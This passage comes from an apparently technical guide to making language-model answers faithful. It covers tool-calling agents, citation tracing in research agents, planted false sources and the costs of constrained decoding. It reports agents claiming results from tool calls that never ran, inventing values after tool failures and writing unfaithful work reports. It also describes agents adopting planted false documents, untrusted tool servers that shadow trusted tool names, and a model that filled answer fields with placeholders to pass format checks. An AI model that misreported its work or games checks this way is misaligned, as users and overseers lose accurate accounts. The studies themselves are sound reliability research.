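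Requiring three models to agree on the translation, instead of using a single translation, cut the service's false approvals from 27 to ten, but it also cut the share of valid answers approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. The ten remaining false approvals came from a misreading shared by all three models or an error in the policy rules. Three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree made 30 false approvals, but they also approved more than twice as many answers as the service did. Of their approvals, 92.4% were right, so most of the service's advantage in false approvals came from approving fewer answers.

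Reviewing the policy rules can improve both measures. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, the first translation allowed no exceptions to the general statement that passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund. But the policy also grants refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The solver reported the contradiction, and a person corrected the rules. Other problems required deciding what the policy meant, such as whether a passenger who flew after a five-hour delay could still claim a refund.

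The review took several hours. On 62 test cases, false approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. The reviewers had used some of these cases while revising the rules and held out only about a third, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

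## Choosing tools and sources and passing results between steps

A check on a translation applies only once the model has written a query or formula. But a model with several tools may answer from memory, look in the wrong place, or run the right query and misstate the result. A tool is a program the model can call by writing its name and arguments. The surrounding code runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it writes a final answer. Engineers call a system that runs this loop an agent.

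### One request and five choices

Suppose the company's agent has a search tool for the annual report, a query tool for the sales database, and a calculator. A user asks how much European revenue grew in 2025, including the UK, and what management says about growth. A successful run looks like this:

1. The model queries the database for the totals of both years and receives 50 and 60.
2. It sends `(60 - 50) / 50` to the calculator and receives 0.2.
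3. It searches the annual report for "growth in Europe" and receives passage P1, "Organic growth in Europe was 9%."
4. It stops calling tools and writes, "European revenue, including the UK, grew by 20% in 2025. Management reports organic growth of 9% (P1)."

The database and the calculator guarantee their own results, but the model makes every decision in between.

| Choice | How it could go wrong here |
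|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model gives a growth rate from memory |
| Which tool to call | It searches the report for revenue and finds only the UK figures |
| Which arguments to use | It queries the UK alone |
| When to stop | It answers after step 2 and never looks for management's statement |
| What to report | It writes that management disputes the 20%, although the 9% measures something else |

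The model also copies the totals from the database result into the calculation. If it writes 66 instead of 60, the calculator correctly returns 0.32 and nothing signals an error. A builder can avoid this copying by having the query compute the growth rate.

### What strict tool arguments guarantee

Several providers offer a strict mode that applies constrained decoding to tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this guarantees that the arguments follow the tool's schema and that the model names only tools it has. For example, a booking tool that expects a numeric passenger count receives 2, not "two". OpenAI similarly guarantees the form of the arguments, provided the schema uses only supported features. Strict mode doesn't make the model call a tool, as *Strict tool calling* notes in the documentation for mistral.rs, an open-source program that runs models.

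The values can still be wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for flights to Tokyo on 1 June without giving the number of travellers. The schema accepts any number from 1 to 10, so a search for four passengers would be valid.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests how often one valid but wrong argument leads to a wrong answer. Seven models worked on tasks with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. Each task ran twice, and in the second run a program replaced one argument of the first call with another valid value, such as Manchester in place of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models could have noticed the wrong result and repeated the call, but they rarely did. All seven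 models are now old, and newer ones may recover more often.

A model can also call one tool with arguments meant for another. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, generated 400 such calls by script and checked each one's tool name, fields and types. The check missed 61 of them (15%) because the arguments also fit the tool that was called. On a more realistic set of tools, it missed only 1.5%, possibly because those tools shared fewer field names. Giving each tool distinctive fields may therefore help the check catch more of these errors.

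### Wrong tools and invented tools

An agent with hundreds of tools usually can't show them all to the model, so a search component first picks a shortlist. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the shortlist's length, using 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one function from each shortlist. In the variable-length condition, a small trained program decided how many functions to show for each request.

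| Functions shown | Right one on the list | Right one chosen, if listed | Right one listed and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Short lists make the model's choice easier but omit the right function more often. The third column exaggerates their advantage, because longer lists also include the right function for harder requests. Some choices counted as wrong may have worked, since the catalogue contains near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. Because the model had to pick something, it called a wrong function whenever the list lacked the right one. A builder can avoid this by adding a "no suitable tool" option.

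Better tool descriptions may not help much. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. When a model chose the wrong tool, it had given the most attention to the right one 80% of the time. Reordering the tools or repeating the right one in the prompt fixed at most 23% of these failures, whereas changing the model's internal computation fixed 59% to 91%. Builders who use a commercial service can't make such changes.

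Calls to nonexistent tools are easier to prevent. Iyer gave ten models 60 prompts each that were meant to provoke faulty calls. The models called a nonexistent tool three times when the service enforced the tool schemas, compared with 34 times when the prompt only described the tools and a program parsed the model's text. The invented names in the second setup included `wipe_disk`. Part of the difference arises because Claude Opus 4.8 made no call for 70% of the prompts under enforcement.

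The service apparently did not enforce tool names for the two small models that made those three calls, because a decoder that blocked every unlisted name could not have produced any of them. A builder can have a program check each call against the list of tools before running it. This guarantees that no invented tool runs, whether or not the provider enforces names.

A correct tool name may still be ambiguous. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to tools on several servers. Two servers may both offer `read_file`, or an untrusted server may offer its own `delete_file`. Iyer tested the same ten models with tools from several servers and counted 154 faulty calls. In 62 of them, an untrusted server offered a tool with the same name as a trusted server's tool, and in 52, equally trusted servers offered tools with the same name. The other 40 named tools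 that no server offered. Requiring the server's name in every call removes the ambiguity but also blocks harmless calls that omit it.

Faulty calls are common in practice, though many do no lasting harm. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of them. The share was 46.6% among runs that failed and 32.3% among runs that solved the task.

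### Skipped calls and misreported results

Some agents report the result of a tool call that never ran. Gurram tested 13 models and found that this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Part of the cause was the surrounding code, which let a model write a call and a final answer together and accepted the answer without running the call. Among the commercial models, 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this code but in 93.5% through its own calling interface. A builder can prevent the problem by stopping generation as soon as the model has written a call.

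Scoring only the final answer can miss these failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a method that looked for words from a reference text, but only 5.6% when Gurram's program also checked the calls, their arguments and the reported values.

A tool call can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned an unusable result. In one example, a banking tool returns `#Zx!!` instead of an account balance. A faithful answer reports that the value is unreadable rather than inventing a balance such as $4,182.30. Over 688 requests, 14.1% of responses stated a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not giving one.

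The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. It was 0% when the result had the status "error", but 45.3% when the status was "ok" and the value read "[REDACTED]". The code around a tool should therefore test each result and replace an unusable one with an explicit error. For example, if the UK figure is missing from the sales database, the query tool should return an error rather than an empty value that the model might treat as zero.

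Sethi and colleagues also tried an instruction that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. False reports fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction gave the model a permitted alternative to giving a value, as a field that may hold `null` does. But every result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one.

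The tool itself may describe its result wrongly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. Suppose the query tool returns only the first 100 rows but labels them "all results". The model will report an incomplete total as complete, and a checker that reads the same text will accept it.

Errors also enter when an agent summarizes a long piece of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports in which coding agents described what they had done. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

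### Where research agents lose the source

A research agent searches the web and writes a long report with citations. It often consists of several agents with separate roles, each working from text that another has written. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced errors through three such systems. One of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, has a planner that outlines the report, searchers that condense web pages, researchers that write notes with citations, and an orchestrator that writes the final text.

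Hirsch and colleagues sampled about 200 outputs per role from 20 research tasks, with fewer for the planner. For each sentence, a language model checked whether the material the agent had received supported it. If so, the model checked whether that material had citations and whether the sentence kept them. The researchers then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back to the agent that had introduced the error.

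| Role in AI-Q | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| Searcher, copied excerpts | 3.8% | 0% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator (writer) | 30.9% | 84.7% |

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements without support in the agent's input, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researcher agents made mistakes most often but caused few of the final errors, partly because many of their notes never reach the report. Another reason is that tracing starts from the report and stops at the first agent with a mistake, so if a researcher invents a claim and the writer then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the writer.

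Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. These figures depend on a model's judgement, which matched the label that human annotators settled on for 76% of 50 test sentences.

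A claim can be faithful to a note and unfaithful to the source behind it:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Annual report (P2) | "UK revenue will reach 16 million in 2026 if the new warehouse opens on time." |
| Researcher's note | UK revenue will reach 16 million in 2026 (P2). |
| Writer's sentence | The company expects UK revenue of 16 million in 2026 (P2). |

The writer reproduced the note correctly and kept its citation, so checking the sentence against the note reveals no error. But the researcher had already dropped the condition about the warehouse. If the source implies the note and the note implies the sentence, then the source implies the sentence. Here the source does not imply the note, and each additional step is another place where an implication can fail. The final sentence therefore has to be checked against the original passage.

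Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's writer excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, the share of claims fully supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the reports' quality score barely changed. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. With standard errors of three to four points, both gains are uncertain.

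### False, outdated and conflicting sources

Tracing every step of an answer back to its source doesn't catch errors in the source, because pointers, citations and support checks compare the answer only with the source. If a misprint in the annual report gave UK revenue as 41 million instead of 14 million, a strict system would return 41 million and reject the correct figure if a model wrote it from memory.

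In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues measured how readily research agents accept a false source. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents that argued for it, and added them to the material the agents could search. They then counted the reports that endorsed the conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or rejected it. The main test combined two open-source agents with three language models.

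Without a false document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did, and adding more made little difference. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered either, but its presentation and timing did:

| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Document looks like a research paper | 61.0% |
| Document looks like a social media post | 37.5% |
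| High-authority institution | 61.0% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% |
| Document arrives before the research starts | 40.5% |
| Document arrives just before the final writing | 85.5% |

The experiment put a tailored false document within the agents' reach every time, so these rates don't measure how often agents go wrong on the open web. But they show that a model can classify a document as false when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as false, and three of those models also powered the agents.

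They also tested two defences on one of the agents, whose adoption rates ranged from 60% to 76% without them. An instruction to verify evidence lowered the range to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%, and one model did worse than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same material, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

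Outdated sources are often easier to handle because a program can compare dates. Suppose a later annual report corrects UK revenue for 2024 from 10 to 11 million. UK growth in 2025 then falls from 40% to about 27%, but the search may still return the old report. If the index stores each document's date and records which figures it replaces, a program can select the newer figure. Someone has to keep these records up to date, and the program should still use the older figure when a user asks what the company originally reported.

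When sources conflict, support can't be defined as logical implication, because contradictory premises imply every sentence. A builder should test each claim against one document at a time and name that document in the answer. "The 2024 report gives 10 million, and the 2025 report gives 11 million" is faithful to both. Recognising a conflict still requires judging what the sources mean. For example, the 20% from the database and management's 9% look contradictory, but both can be true.

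### Limiting the model's choices

Ordinary code can select the tools for question types that the builder knows in advance. If a user picks "revenue growth" and a region from a menu, the code can run the query, compute the rate and fetch management's sentence every time. The model then doesn't decide whether to call a tool, which one to use, or when to stop. But someone has to define and maintain each route, and questions outside the menu need another path. If users type their questions, a model has to classify them first, and if it picks the wrong class, the code returns a correct answer to a different question.

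Written instructions are a weaker form of routing because they make the right route more likely but don't enforce it. For example, OpenAI lets a model call tools from a program it has written, and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to assign each way of calling tools to a specific stage of the work.

On some Claude models, builders can also use a setting to force a tool call, either to a tool the model chooses or to one they specify. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the service starts the model's response with the call, so the model can't write an explanation first. Anthropic says the forced call also skips the model's step-by-step reasoning. Several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error if the setting is used. For these models, Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* suggests naming the tool in the instructions or using strict mode,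 but neither guarantees a call.

The builder's own code can guarantee a tool call with any model, either by running the call before the model starts or by withholding any answer produced without one. This adds delay and some needless calls. It can also force a guess. If a user asks only "How much did it grow?", the mandatory query must still specify a region, which the user hasn't given.

The program can prevent misreporting by sending results directly to the reader instead of through the model, with the 20% in a template and management's sentence as a quotation. The reader then has to work out how the two figures relate.

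If the model does write the answer, a log can link each claim to a tool call. The program gives every call an identifier and stores its tool, arguments, time and unedited result. It can then check each figure against the logged results, much as Solatorio's protocol checks figures against database records, and reject any that don't match. This prevents numbers attributed to calls that never ran from reaching the reader. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary activity logs are insufficient because they record which documents an agent opened but not which passage supports which claim. They propose measuring how many claims are linked to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much effort checking takes.

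Searching the tool results for each number in an answer is a poor substitute for identifiers. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld answers containing a number absent from every result or following repeated tool errors. List numbering and parts of dates often triggered the number rule. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, the monitor withheld 186 answers. An ordinary run had answered 86 of those tasks correctly, and withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught more errors.

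A controlled source list limits the agent to documents that someone has approved. It would have kept out the false documents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues if the approvers had checked who published each one. An impressive name would not be enough for approval, since apparent authority made the agents more likely to accept a false conclusion. The list can't correct a misprint in an approved report. It also excludes useful documents that nobody has reviewed, so the system has to abstain when the answer is only in one of them.

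## Weighing what the constraints cost in capability

A list of approved sources can exclude a document the user needs, and a grammar can block text the model needs to work out its answer. In a small example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 but may output only a JSON record with an `answer` field. It writes 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. When the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then fills in the record, it gives the right answer, 14. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether such errors come from the mask or from the format it enforces.

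### The finding of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on tasks such as school maths problems and joining the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the maths problems in plain text, but 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema, although nearly all of those outputs parsed. Results differed for classification, where Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, chose the right diagnosis from 49 diseases more often when the service enforced JSON, perhaps because the model had fewer ways to phrase an answer.

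Part of the loss on reasoning tasks came from the order of the output. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning came too late to help. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a service that enforces a full schema. The model scored 91.7% on maths with the schema and 94.6% in plain text, but it did slightly better with the schema on last letters.

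These results show that a format can lower accuracy, but they are weak evidence against masking. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to 49.3% because of the prompt alone, with no mask. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also reports mistakes in the prompts. Two versions of one task listed seven options but told the model to choose from "four".

### Why a grammar needs room for reasoning

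Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that some grammars limit what a model can compute. Suppose a user asks whether one company controls another through a chain of subsidiaries, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". A person would follow the chain link by link, but the model has to choose its only token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the chain is.

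According to the theorem, a model in this position can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Finding a path through a network is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If TC⁰ circuits could do it for networks of every size, the two classes would be equal, but complexity theorists widely believe they differ.

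Space for reasoning removes this limit:

```
output = reasoning answer
answer = "yes" | "no"
```

The model can now write down one link, read it back and continue from there. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any computation with a polynomial number of steps, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out under a grammar of this form, but they do not prove that a particular trained model will.

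The theorem assumes that the grammar allows only finitely many outputs, that the model has a fixed number of layers, and that its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. The conclusion about chains of companies also assumes that TC⁰ and NL differ. That conclusion concerns inputs of every length, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail on a chain of three companies. The theorem doesn't cover schemas with a text field of unlimited length, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit applies to them.

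CRANE lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between the markers `<<` and `>>`. On maths problems whose answers are formulas, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% when the grammar applied throughout. It also solved 29% with free reasoning and no grammar, but 18% of the formulas it wrote that way did not parse.

### What the request costs and what the mask costs

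A required format can do harm through the prompt, which asks the model to reason and format at once, and through the mask, which removes tokens during generation. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by giving models the same prompt with and without the mask. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. Their formats included a field for reasoning before the answer.

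On the six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request for a format cost 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask a further 1.6. Those figures come from prompts that contained both the grammar and examples. The averages over all the prompts are similar:

| Condition | Right answers | Outputs in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
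| Format requested and masked | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The result implies a limit on what better decoders can achieve. Grammar-aligned decoding, which D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had helped develop, corrects only the distortion the mask introduces. If the mask lowers scores by 1.6 points, a perfect correction could recover little more than that on these tasks.

The table also shows why a builder might accept the loss in capability. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as right even if its format was invalid, which suits a study of reasoning. A program that accepts only valid records would have rejected 44% of the unmasked outputs.

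Shorter reasoning seems to explain much of the loss. Of about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% were shorter in the required format than in free text. Correct answers became wrong most often where the format changed the length most, with or without the mask. Scoring can exaggerate the loss. On the maths problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers and 6.6 when a language model judged them, because the program missed correct answers inside the markup.

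Most of the recent closed models lost little or nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when prompted to use a format, and enforcing JSON did them little harm. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points with the format prompt and 8.0 with enforced JSON.

GPT-5.4 nano was the exception under enforcement. Its accuracy on maths fell by 59.4 points when the service enforced an XML grammar. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which fit the grammar and would pass a format check. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on enforced JSON but not on other grammars. They could not test enforced XML on the Claude and Grok models, whose services enforce only JSON.

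A constraint that doesn't lower a model's score on one task may lower it on a harder one. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, including a JSON schema that lowered a smaller Haiku model's score by 36 points. Haiku scored 80.7% with equally detailed instructions in prose, so prompt length was not the cause. The paper argues that strong models seem unaffected because the tests don't use all of their capacity. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5, so the choice of task and schema must matter too.

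### Why other tests blame the mask

Reddy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same set of competition maths problems. Describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered the accuracy of six open models by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 71.4% in free text, 71.2% with the description, and 43.6% with the mask added.

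Their schema probably explains the difference. The record in their printed example has only an answer field. Without the mask, a model can ignore the description and reason before answering, but with the mask it must answer immediately. The experiment then measures the effect of losing that reasoning, as in the theorem by Banerjee and colleagues, rather than the effect of masking on a format that leaves room for reasoning.

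The effect also varies by model. In a further test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by no more than 5.7 points in either direction. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in an early run because a token limit cut off its reasoning. The paper advises builders to compare accuracy with and without the constraint on the model they intend to use.

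### When masking cannot lower accuracy

The October 2026 study *Constrained Decoding* tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only the decoder. On school maths and last-letter tasks, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in every comparison.

The paper supports this with an inequality. Let x be the prompt, r the reasoning that the model has already written, and y* the correct answer as an exact string. Let Z₍t₎ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t of y*. If p is the model's own probability and q the probability under the mask, then

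q(y* | x, r) = p(y* | x, r) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z₍T₎) ≥ p(y* | x, r).

Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the probability smaller. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.8 at one step and 1 at all others, the correct answer becomes 25% more likely. A decoder that always picks the most probable token can't lose a correct answer either, because the mask never removes a token of y*.

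The inequality rests on three conditions:

- The prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask.
- The constraint allows the correct answer.
- Only the string y* counts as correct, so a right answer in a forbidden format counts as wrong.

The last condition greatly affected the results. Without a mask, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school maths in JSON because almost none of its outputs parsed under the study's strict rules, which rejected even valid JSON inside a Markdown code block. With the mask, it scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues would have credited correct answers in the wrong format. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, and both attribute most of the difference between free text and structured formats to the prompt and the format.

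The first condition explains how Lee and colleagues could still measure a small loss. Their mask also covered the reasoning, so it could change how the model reasoned. For example, their XML grammar banned `<` and `>` from the reasoning text, although both are common in mathematics. *Constrained Decoding* acknowledges that no general rule predicts how a constraint will affect reasoning. When the researchers forced answers to competition problems to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

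Much of the improvement came from knowledge about the answer rather than from the format. In the last-letter task, four names always give four letters, so the researchers added this as a rule. The models below reasoned freely before the constrained answer:

| Model | No mask | JSON format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
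| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

In one case, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". With the rule applied, the model answered "oyaa". A developer can use the same kind of rule to require a four-digit year or cap a percentage at 100.

Masking can satisfy the inequality and still distort the output distribution, because wrong answers that fit the format also gain probability. Each valid string has its own Z values, and the smaller they are, the more the string gains. In the earlier example with region labels, the right label gained one percentage point and a wrong one gained 89, but an accuracy test would record only the first change. The inequality puts no limit on wrong answers, so an evaluation of a grounded system has to count those that fit the format as well as the right answers.

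### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The studies disagree about the cause, but they mostly agree that the remedy is to let the model reason before the constraint applies. The simplest version puts a free-text reasoning field at the start of the schema. *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses such fields throughout a schema for logic problems. With this schema, accuracy was at most 0.1 points below that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one benchmark and 0.4 to 1.4 points above it on the others.

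In-Writing, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, lets the model reason in free text until it produces the token that ends a response. The decoder intercepts this token and starts the constrained answer instead of stopping. When an opening brace could also trigger the constrained answer, a brace in the middle of the reasoning cut it short, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school maths fell from 93.4% to 61.9%.

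With a second formatting pass, the model answers in free text, and the same or another model then converts the answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over one-pass formatting in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Hidden reasoning before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

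Reddy and colleagues combine the second pass with a mask. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the constrained output with that draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask removes less probability. At a step where the allowed tokens have total probability α, the distortion is log(1/α), which is zero when α is 1.

| Method | Accuracy with the constraint throughout | Accuracy with the method | Extra cost |
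|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | 29% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, formulas) | 38% | About 130 tokens of reasoning |
| In-Writing | 85.7% (Qwen3.5-9B, school maths) | 93.4% | 5 to 20 tokens more than free reasoning |
| Second formatting pass | 85.7% (same test) | 92.1% | A second call and up to twice the tokens |
| Draft, then constraint | 86.4% (Qwen2.5-14B, school maths) | 95.2% | A full draft and a second generation |

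Only the two rows with Qwen3.5-9B are comparable, because the others come from different tests. Nguyen and colleagues developed the method that did better in that comparison. They also report higher scores than CRANE on the formula problems, but they graded those answers by hand and more leniently.

A draft doesn't always recover all the accuracy lost under the mask. On competition maths, Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.0% in free text, 47.6% under the mask and 58.6% with a draft. Across the six models, the draft recovered between a third and three-quarters of the loss.

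The final formatting step can also record a different answer from the one the model reached in its reasoning. In one case from Nguyen and colleagues, the reasoning ended with "The final answer is $52,500", but the constrained field contained 52. The schema may have allowed only digits, which would have blocked the comma after 52. In another case, the reasoning ended with 0 and the field contained 30. The reasoning had reached a wrong answer in both cases, but the same fault could also replace a correct one.

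A program that searches the reasoning for the value in the field would catch the first error only if it compared complete numbers, since 52 is part of 52,500. It would miss the second, because 30 appears earlier in the reasoning as the number of letters already stamped. A safer design has ordinary code copy the number that follows a fixed phrase, such as "The final answer is", and reject the output if the phrase is missing.

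A separate formatting model can also repair an answer it was only meant to transcribe. In the records of the 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues found cases where the second model had done this, for example by removing hyphens between letters. Such repairs raise a benchmark score, but in a grounded system they mean that a model has edited the answer after the reasoning ended, so checks against the source have to run on the final record.

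### Questions and answers that constraints exclude

Some questions have no answer in the permitted form, however well the model reasons. A query on the sales table can compute how much revenue grew but not why. If the schema has a single field for growth, the model can't return both 15% and 20% and explain the two readings of the question. The builder can add fields for cases like these, but only if someone has foreseen them.

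A schema also cannot express some rules. In *Prove What You Can*, a program therefore checks after parsing that every step of an argument has a unique identifier and cites only earlier steps. The check adds little overhead, since only 34 of 4,085 responses (0.8%) needed a correction.

Restricting a model's wording can reduce its accuracy even when the permitted words can express the answer. *Constrained Decoding* includes a small test in which models classified film reviews. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the decoder banned the labels "Positive" and "Negative" and allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". A builder should therefore choose labels the model would use anyway and state them in the prompt.

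A system that can only quote cannot synthesise. In the running example, a useful answer would explain why the database's 20% and management's 9% differ. If no sentence in the annual report compares the two figures, such a system can only show them side by side and leave the comparison to the reader.

Even a constraint on layout can make prose worse. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write directly in LaTeX, a model judge rated the texts 5 to 16 points lower, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. A second pass recovered part of the loss. In a study of short summaries by Reddy and colleagues, a model judge preferred summaries based on a free draft to those written under a constraint about 80% of the time, including for faithfulness. These are only a model's judgments, but they suggest that a constraint on form can reduce faithfulness.

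Stricter checks also make a system abstain more often. FOL-Proof made no mistakes in one test but answered only a quarter of the questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose an unconstrained system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, while a constrained one answers 59 correctly and one incorrectly and declines the rest. The constraint prevents nine errors but loses 31 correct answers. If declining does no harm in itself, the constraint is worthwhile only when the harm from one error outweighs the benefit of about 3.4 correct answers. An error may well be that harmful in a medical dosing system, but it may not be in a tool for exploring sales data.

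Constraints also need upkeep. If the company starts selling in Asia and nobody adds the region to the schema, the mask excludes every correct answer about Asia. The model then has to pick something wrong unless the schema lets it abstain, as happens when a citation is compulsory and no passage fits. Definitions in a semantic layer, templates and lists of approved sources need the same upkeep.

Delay depends on how much of the output is constrained, because the engine has to compute a mask for every constrained token. If a JSON record contains the reasoning, the reasoning tokens need masks too. Constraining only the final answer avoids most of that work. A second pass adds another call, in which the model also has to process the whole first answer.

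### Matching the constraint to the task

For most tasks, a builder can limit the loss of capability by constraining only the parts of the output that a program will use or that must match the source exactly.

| Task | Suitable constraint | What to leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items into fixed categories | A list of labels that includes "none of these" | Reasoning before the label, if the categories are hard to tell apart |
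| Extracting fields from a document | A schema that allows `null`, with pointers for exact values | Reasoning before each difficult field |
| Quoting rules or guidelines | Pointers to complete sentences or sections | The choice of passages, subject to review |
| Reporting figures from a database | Approved metrics, a query built by code and a template | The model's interpretation of the question, shown to the user |
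| Solving problems in several steps | A format and range for the final answer only | All the reasoning |
| Translating rules into logic | A grammar for the formula, followed by checks on its meaning | Reasoning before the formula |
| Calling tools | Strict arguments and a fixed list of tools, with an option to ask the user | The plan between calls |
| Comparing or summarising documents | A valid citation or a statement of abstention for every sentence | The wording, with a separate check for support |
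| Open-ended writing | None during writing, with formatting in a second pass | The whole draft |

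## Testing a system that claims guaranteed faithfulness

Suppose a supplier offers the company a question-answering system for its sales data and annual report, and advertises it as "guaranteed hallucination-free". A model writes a database query, a program inserts the result into the answer through pointers, and the decoder blocks citations to passages that don't exist. Before buying the system, the company needs to know which properties hold for every answer and how often the others fail.

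### An acceptance procedure

A tester can work through five steps, in this order:

1. Write each claimed property as a sentence that a program could test. "The system never hallucinates" doesn't qualify. "Every number in a displayed answer equals the table cell logged for it, after rounding to whole millions" does, because a program can compare the answer, the log and the table. If the supplier can't write such a sentence for a property, the tester has to measure that property in step 5.
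2. List what each sentence assumes, and find a way to check each assumption. Here, the table must not change between the query and the display, the code that fills in the numbers must be correct, and the provider must enforce the decoding rule for the model in use. The last assumption needs a fresh check whenever the provider changes the model.
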